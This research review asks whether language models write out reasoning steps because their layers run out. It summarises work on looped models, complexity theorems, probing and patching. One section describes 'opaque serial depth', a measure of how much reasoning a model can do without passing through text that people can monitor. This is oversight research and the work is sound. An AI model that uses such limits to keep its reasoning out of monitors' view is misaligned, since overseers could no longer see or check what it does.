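Hidden thoughts help in every row, but with a prime modulus they help far less than written steps do. Six thoughts in a 3-layer model may provide too few layers for 31 sequential steps. Liang and Pan tested 1 to 20 thoughts and 2 to 7 layers, but adding more of either did not reliably lengthen the chain of intermediate results. They tested only modulus 50, where a shortcut makes computing the whole chain largely unnecessary. Repeating the test with modulus 41 would show whether extra depth helps when there is no shortcut.

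Training on written steps seems to make the intermediate results appear. When the researchers removed both the teacher's training objective and the comparison between teacher and student, they could no longer reliably decode even the last intermediate results.

### What a model has to learn about its extra depth

Feedback works best when the model has to repeat one simple operation, such as updating a single bit in parity or adding another number to a total. CODI's results on two-step problems also fit the prediction, and its training included the written intermediate result. Huginn had far more layers than "(9 + 8) * 2" should require, but it had no comparable training in how to divide such a problem among its loops.

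Looping may still make it easier for models to learn to use their depth. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that looped models rely more on their later layers than ordinary models, by measures like the depth score of Csordás and colleagues. But *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a survey of looped models, says the evidence for a literal hidden chain of thought is mixed and depends on depth.

Liang and Pan trained an ordinary 3-layer model only on the answers to their five-step problems, and it formed the intermediate results one after another at successive input positions. In a deeper, 5-layer model, they found little or no trace of these results.

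## Does the limit explain why models write out their reasoning?

Ordinary language models have no feedback connections, but they can return a late result to the first layer by writing it down. This solves the problem of lateness completely and several other problems too, so the large gains from written steps don't show that late results are what limits models. Proofs about the limits of a single forward pass concern problems whose size grows without bound, so they have little bearing on "(3 + 4) × 5 =". Experiments on short problems suggest that models sometimes rely on writing because of their training, even when they have enough layers to solve the problem without it.

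### What writing "7" changes

Suppose a 32-layer model forms the sum in "(3 + 4) × 5 =" at layer 24. If it must answer immediately, eight layers remain for the multiplication. If it first writes "7 × 5 =", the 7 only has to be ready by layer 32, where the unembedding step turns it into a token. That token enters the next forward pass at the first layer. At the new "=", the model can read the 7 from the start and has all 32 layers for the multiplication.

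When a model writes out its steps, only one step at a time has to fit into its layers. A chain of a hundred operations therefore needs more tokens than a shorter chain, but no more layers.

A written token carries much less information than a hidden state because it is a single choice from the vocabulary, but this can help with arithmetic. Llama 3 8B adds numbers using many rough heuristics, so when the sum is 7, its hidden state may also partly support 6 and 8. Once the model has written "7", the next step starts from exactly 7.

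The written 7 also has the same form as any other 7 in a prompt, and it passes through the layers that have learned to multiply. Writing would therefore help even if the model had plenty of layers left but its upper layers couldn't multiply, or couldn't use a 7 in its computed form. It would also help a model that never computes the 7 when it has to answer at once, because writing out the steps makes the 7 the next token it has to produce. The late-result explanation and its main rivals therefore all predict a gain from writing.

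### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define a measure of how much sequential computation a model can do without writing. They want to know when a model's reasoning has to pass through text that people can monitor.

They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. Each written token ends one path and starts another, so a longer chain of thought hardly increases the opaque serial depth.

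A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output shows how to count depth. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then applies an activation function, which takes two sequential steps. Each neuron in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the results and applies the function. The addition takes two steps because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time, so this layer takes four steps. The output takes three steps, one for multiplication and two for addition. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

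The sums in a transformer are longer, but their depth grows only with the logarithm of their length. With L layers, T tokens and hidden states of D numbers, the opaque serial depth is

O(L × (log T + log D))

so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T operations. At the model's maximum length, about 131,000 tokens, this comes to 11,662. The much smaller Gemma 3 1B has an upper bound of 4,490.

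These figures are upper bounds. The researchers count the depth of one circuit that computes the same thing as the network, but a shallower one may exist, and finding the shallowest is probably intractable for a large network. Their automatic calculator, which misses some simplifications, gives an upper bound of 14,856 for the same 27B model.

The calculation uses only the model's architecture, so a copy of Gemma 3 27B with random weights would have the same upper bound, even though it couldn't add 3 and 4. The bound limits what training could achieve, but it doesn't measure how much depth the trained model uses or how many of the 11,662 operations a single addition takes.

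### A second measure of depth

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific rule for what counts as interpretable. Under its measure, NLS depth, a token can interrupt the path only if the model first learned to produce it as human-readable material in pretraining. The rule also requires that developers haven't added new kinds of output, such as hidden states, or modified the model to treat its tokens as another type of data. Ordinary later training doesn't affect the measure, even if it makes the written reasoning hard to read.

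They also allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer, this gives

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and 8,192 tokens, each layer contributes 78 operations, for a total of about 2,500. Doubling the number of layers doubles the total, while doubling the size of the hidden states adds only four operations per layer. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

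NLS depth also measures what a model could do rather than what it does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because it contains long sequences of operations that do very little computation, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. Stepwise Internalization, the method that trains a model to drop its written steps, leaves NLS depth unchanged, so a 12-layer GPT-2 has the same depth before and after it learns to multiply nine-digit numbers without them.

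GPT-6 Astra may be a larger example. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that its computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra solves far more competition problems without written steps. Greater depth may have contributed, but because the increase is at most twofold, much of the gain probably comes from what Astra has learned to do with its layers, or from memorised problems.

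### What the complexity results prove

Other researchers have studied which problems a transformer could solve with ideal weights. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) let the number of written tokens grow with the input length, n.

| Written tokens | Problems that some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth with counting gates can solve |
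| About log n | At most those that need an amount of memory proportional to log n |
| About n | At least everything that a finite-state machine can decide |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly those that a computer can solve in a number of steps limited by some power of n |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The positive results in the last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that proofs of such results usually have the model simulate a machine. The written tokens record the machine's state, and each forward pass carries out the next step.

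In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a logical circuit with T gates can. They also trained models on several tasks. Models that wrote out their steps succeeded once they had more than a small number of layers, while those that didn't needed many layers for the more serial tasks or failed at them altogether.

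*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that for any fixed number of layers, there is a problem size at which no transformer can evaluate all arithmetic expressions without written steps, even if its hidden states grow as a power of the problem size. The proof translates logical formulas into arithmetic expressions with the same value. It assumes that circuits of fixed depth can't evaluate all logical formulas, which is widely believed but unproven.

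The theorem establishes only that a model with a given number of layers fails at some problem size, which could be ten operations or ten billion, so it doesn't show that a model would fail on "(3 + 4) × 5 =". A large enough model can solve problems of any fixed size with few layers, since it could store a table of answers.

Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence if the prompt is long enough relative to the information its attention can carry. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that length for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The theorem guarantees failure only for prompts of about 10^(10^34) tokens or more, while real prompts have hundreds or thousands.

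### Why many steps need little depth

The number of operations in a problem can be much larger than its serial depth. To add 32 numbers, a model can add 16 pairs, then eight pairs of results, and so on, finishing in five rounds. Attention can be even faster because it can average over all positions at once, and multiplying that average by the number of terms gives the sum.

Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough to learn parity. Without feedback connections, Qwen3 1.7B did little better than guessing on parity, so it had probably not learned a parallel method, even though the extra depth from the connections helped.

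A model can also regroup mixed operations. "Multiply by 5, then add 2" followed by "multiply by 3, then add 1" is the same as "multiply by 15, then add 7". By merging pairs of steps like this, it could handle 16 steps in about four rounds.

A model can merge neighbouring pairs even when it composes permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects), a task that probably lies outside TC⁰. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that models whose depth grows with log n can solve some important problems that are probably outside TC⁰.

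The same paper reports that writing log n tokens doesn't take a transformer beyond TC⁰. Intuitively, so few tokens can form only a manageable number of different texts, so a wide circuit could try them all in parallel. Writing down one or two results therefore adds no theoretical power. It can still help a great deal in practice, and this benefit must come from how trained models use their layers rather than from getting past the limits in these theorems.

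### Where small models run out of layers

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for the limit experimentally in *Ceiling of a Task*. They trained small transformers to combine sequences of 8 to 128 elements from a finite group, such as permutations, into a single element. For one of the groups, which contains 60 permutations of five objects, a transformer can do no better than guess in a single pass when the sequence is long enough.

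Models trained without written steps were accurate on short sequences, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. Models with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences than models with fewer. This is good evidence that depth can be the limit, because the task stayed the same while the number of layers changed. Models that wrote down the running product after each element solved sequences of every length.

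But when the researchers erased these models' written steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance on every group, even the least serial one, where a single pass can in principle do much better. The models had learned to get the answer only from their written steps. A model can therefore depend on writing even when it has enough layers to do the task in one pass.

Larger open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on competition mathematics when He and colleagues erased their reasoning. Shuffling the sentences didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. The finished text seems to work as a store of results that the model can read in any order. But these models were also trained extensively to answer after written reasoning, so their losses don't measure what their layers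 could do with different training.

### When a value becomes readable

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, a study published in 2026, examined when models compute the values they write. A typical problem is

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write the steps. The models then copied the equations, wrote "B = 5", inserted the 5 into the equation for A, and wrote "A = 6". The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, and counted a value as readable once a probe predicted it with more than 90% accuracy.

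In Qwen2.5-7B, no probe on the question itself did better than 50.5% for B or 17.9% for A. B became readable one token before the model wrote the 5, and A became readable only in the last equation. Eight other open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

The models may still have been able to compute the values earlier. The pattern was the same when the equations came in the order of calculation, as in "A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A". Qwen could have computed A while reading the first equation, since adding 2 and 3 fits into one forward pass, yet the best probe on the question reached only 49.2%. Training had probably given the model little reason to do the addition before it needed the result.

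Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to study how the models use a written value. They kept the written text fixed and replaced hidden states with ones from a problem with different numbers, covering one equation and four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing states in the written steps could change the final answer, while replacing states in the question had little effect. The second finding is less informative because the written steps repeat all the numbers in the question.

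In a more specific test, the 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended strongly on the hidden states at "B = 5" but not on those at "B = 2 + 3", where the model had done the addition. The model therefore seems to read the stored result instead of adding again, as expected if writing makes results available to the lower layers.

Writing out the steps doesn't prevent every error. Llama 3.2 3B solved only 38% of problems with three operations even when it wrote out every step. When it got simpler problems wrong, the probe had often found the correct value at an earlier token. In one case, the value was 4 but the model wrote 0. The model could use all its layers for each written step, so a late result is an unlikely cause of these errors.

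### One written number

Kudo and colleagues also tested shorter answers on the same two-step problems. Qwen2.5-7B got 99.5% right when it wrote only the results, "B = 5, A = 6", and 77.8% when it had to give "A = 6" immediately. Writing a single intermediate result eliminated almost all the errors. The fixed format gave the model no chance to check its work or try again, so error correction can't explain the gain.

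If late results explain the failures, the model still computes B in those cases, but too late to use it. A probe should then find B in the upper layers even when the answer is wrong. But when the model answered directly, the best probe for B reached only 79.2%, close to the share of problems the model solved. B may therefore have been missing in many of the failures.

This comparison uses overall averages, but the best layer for reading B may differ between problems. Kudo and colleagues could check the prediction by running the probes separately on the problems the model got right and those it got wrong.

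### Moving hidden states from written reasoning

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested whether the hidden states behind written reasoning would help a model that has to answer directly. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B write out solutions to GSM8K word problems and saved the hidden states. They then gave each model the same question, told it not to show any steps, and replaced the hidden state at the last prompt token with a saved one from the same layer.

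| Model | Direct answer | Written steps | At least one patch worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

As with back-patching, the last column counts a question as solved if any patch gives the right answer. The researchers tried every written token at about half of the layers, which allows roughly 2,400 attempts for a 150-token solution. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size, about a fifth of those patches still worked.

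Many patches also made the model start writing steps again, despite the instruction. For Llama, patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when they led to full written reasoning but only 10.8% of the time when they led to a bare answer, which is not much more often than the unpatched model. The experiment therefore mostly shows that a hidden state can restart written reasoning.

If the patches worked by supplying a missing intermediate result, states from the tokens that give those results should work best. In Llama, patches using those states succeeded 19.2% of the time, compared with 41.8% for states from verbs. States from early in the written solution also worked better than later ones, even though more of the calculation was complete at the later points.

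A better test of the late-result explanation would take the hidden state at a written "7" and insert it, at layers chosen in advance, into a run where the model answers "(3 + 4) × 5 =" without writing out steps. The test would count only an immediate answer.

### Other reasons for writing

Models learn from text in which people solve problems step by step, so they may have far more practice with written calculations than with direct answers. Li and colleagues point out that copying examples in the prompt can't be the whole reason writing out steps helps, because asking a model to think step by step helps even when the prompt contains no examples. But such a model has seen worked solutions in training.

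Kurtulush cites an early experiment on GSM8K in which a model with 6 billion parameters reached 20.6% when fine-tuned to write solutions but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to give answers alone. Habit alone can't explain this gap, because training the model to answer directly should have removed it. But the gap still doesn't show that the model had too few layers, because a final answer also gives it much less to learn from than a complete solution.

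Writing out the steps can also turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. In Yu's experiments, changes in order and format badly hurt direct answers but did little harm when the models wrote out the steps. In Kudo and colleagues' full format, the model copies the equations in a convenient order before calculating anything.

On longer problems, a model can correct mistakes in its written reasoning, whereas it gets only one attempt when it answers directly. This ability may matter a lot for current reasoning models, but the experiments on short arithmetic described here don't measure it.

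Kurtulush's own measurements show that these reasons are hard to separate with ordinary benchmarks. Written reasoning raised the scores of three open models by 54 to 68 points on two sets of maths problems, but by at most 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Without written steps, the models did worse on problems that required more sequential steps, but their accuracy stayed roughly level when they wrote the steps out. A depth limit would produce these results, but longer problems also offer more chances for error, and worked solutions are especially common in mathematics.

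The results on programming tasks fit a depth limit less well. Writing out reasoning before the program lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, by 28.7 points, but raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, by 23.2 points. If models wrote out their reasoning mainly because they had too few layers, the model with fewer layers should have gained more. This test is loose because both models wrote out a whole program with or without the reasoning.

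Controlled changes to the written text would separate the explanations better. Before answering "(3 + 4) × 5 =", a model could write one of the following:

| Written before the answer | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| "3 + 4 = 7" | A gain fits every explanation |
| "Add 3 and 4, then multiply by 5" | A gain points to an unfamiliar format, since this contains no result |
| A row of dots of the same length | A gain points to a need for more parallel computation |
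| "3 + 4 = 8" | An answer of 40 means the model uses the written result, while 35 means it corrects or ignores it |

Researchers can't tell from any of these texts whether the 7 forms too late or the upper layers haven't learned to multiply it, because writing the 7 fixes both problems. To find out, they would have to compare models that differ only in their number of layers, as He and colleagues did, or insert the 7 as a hidden state at different layers.
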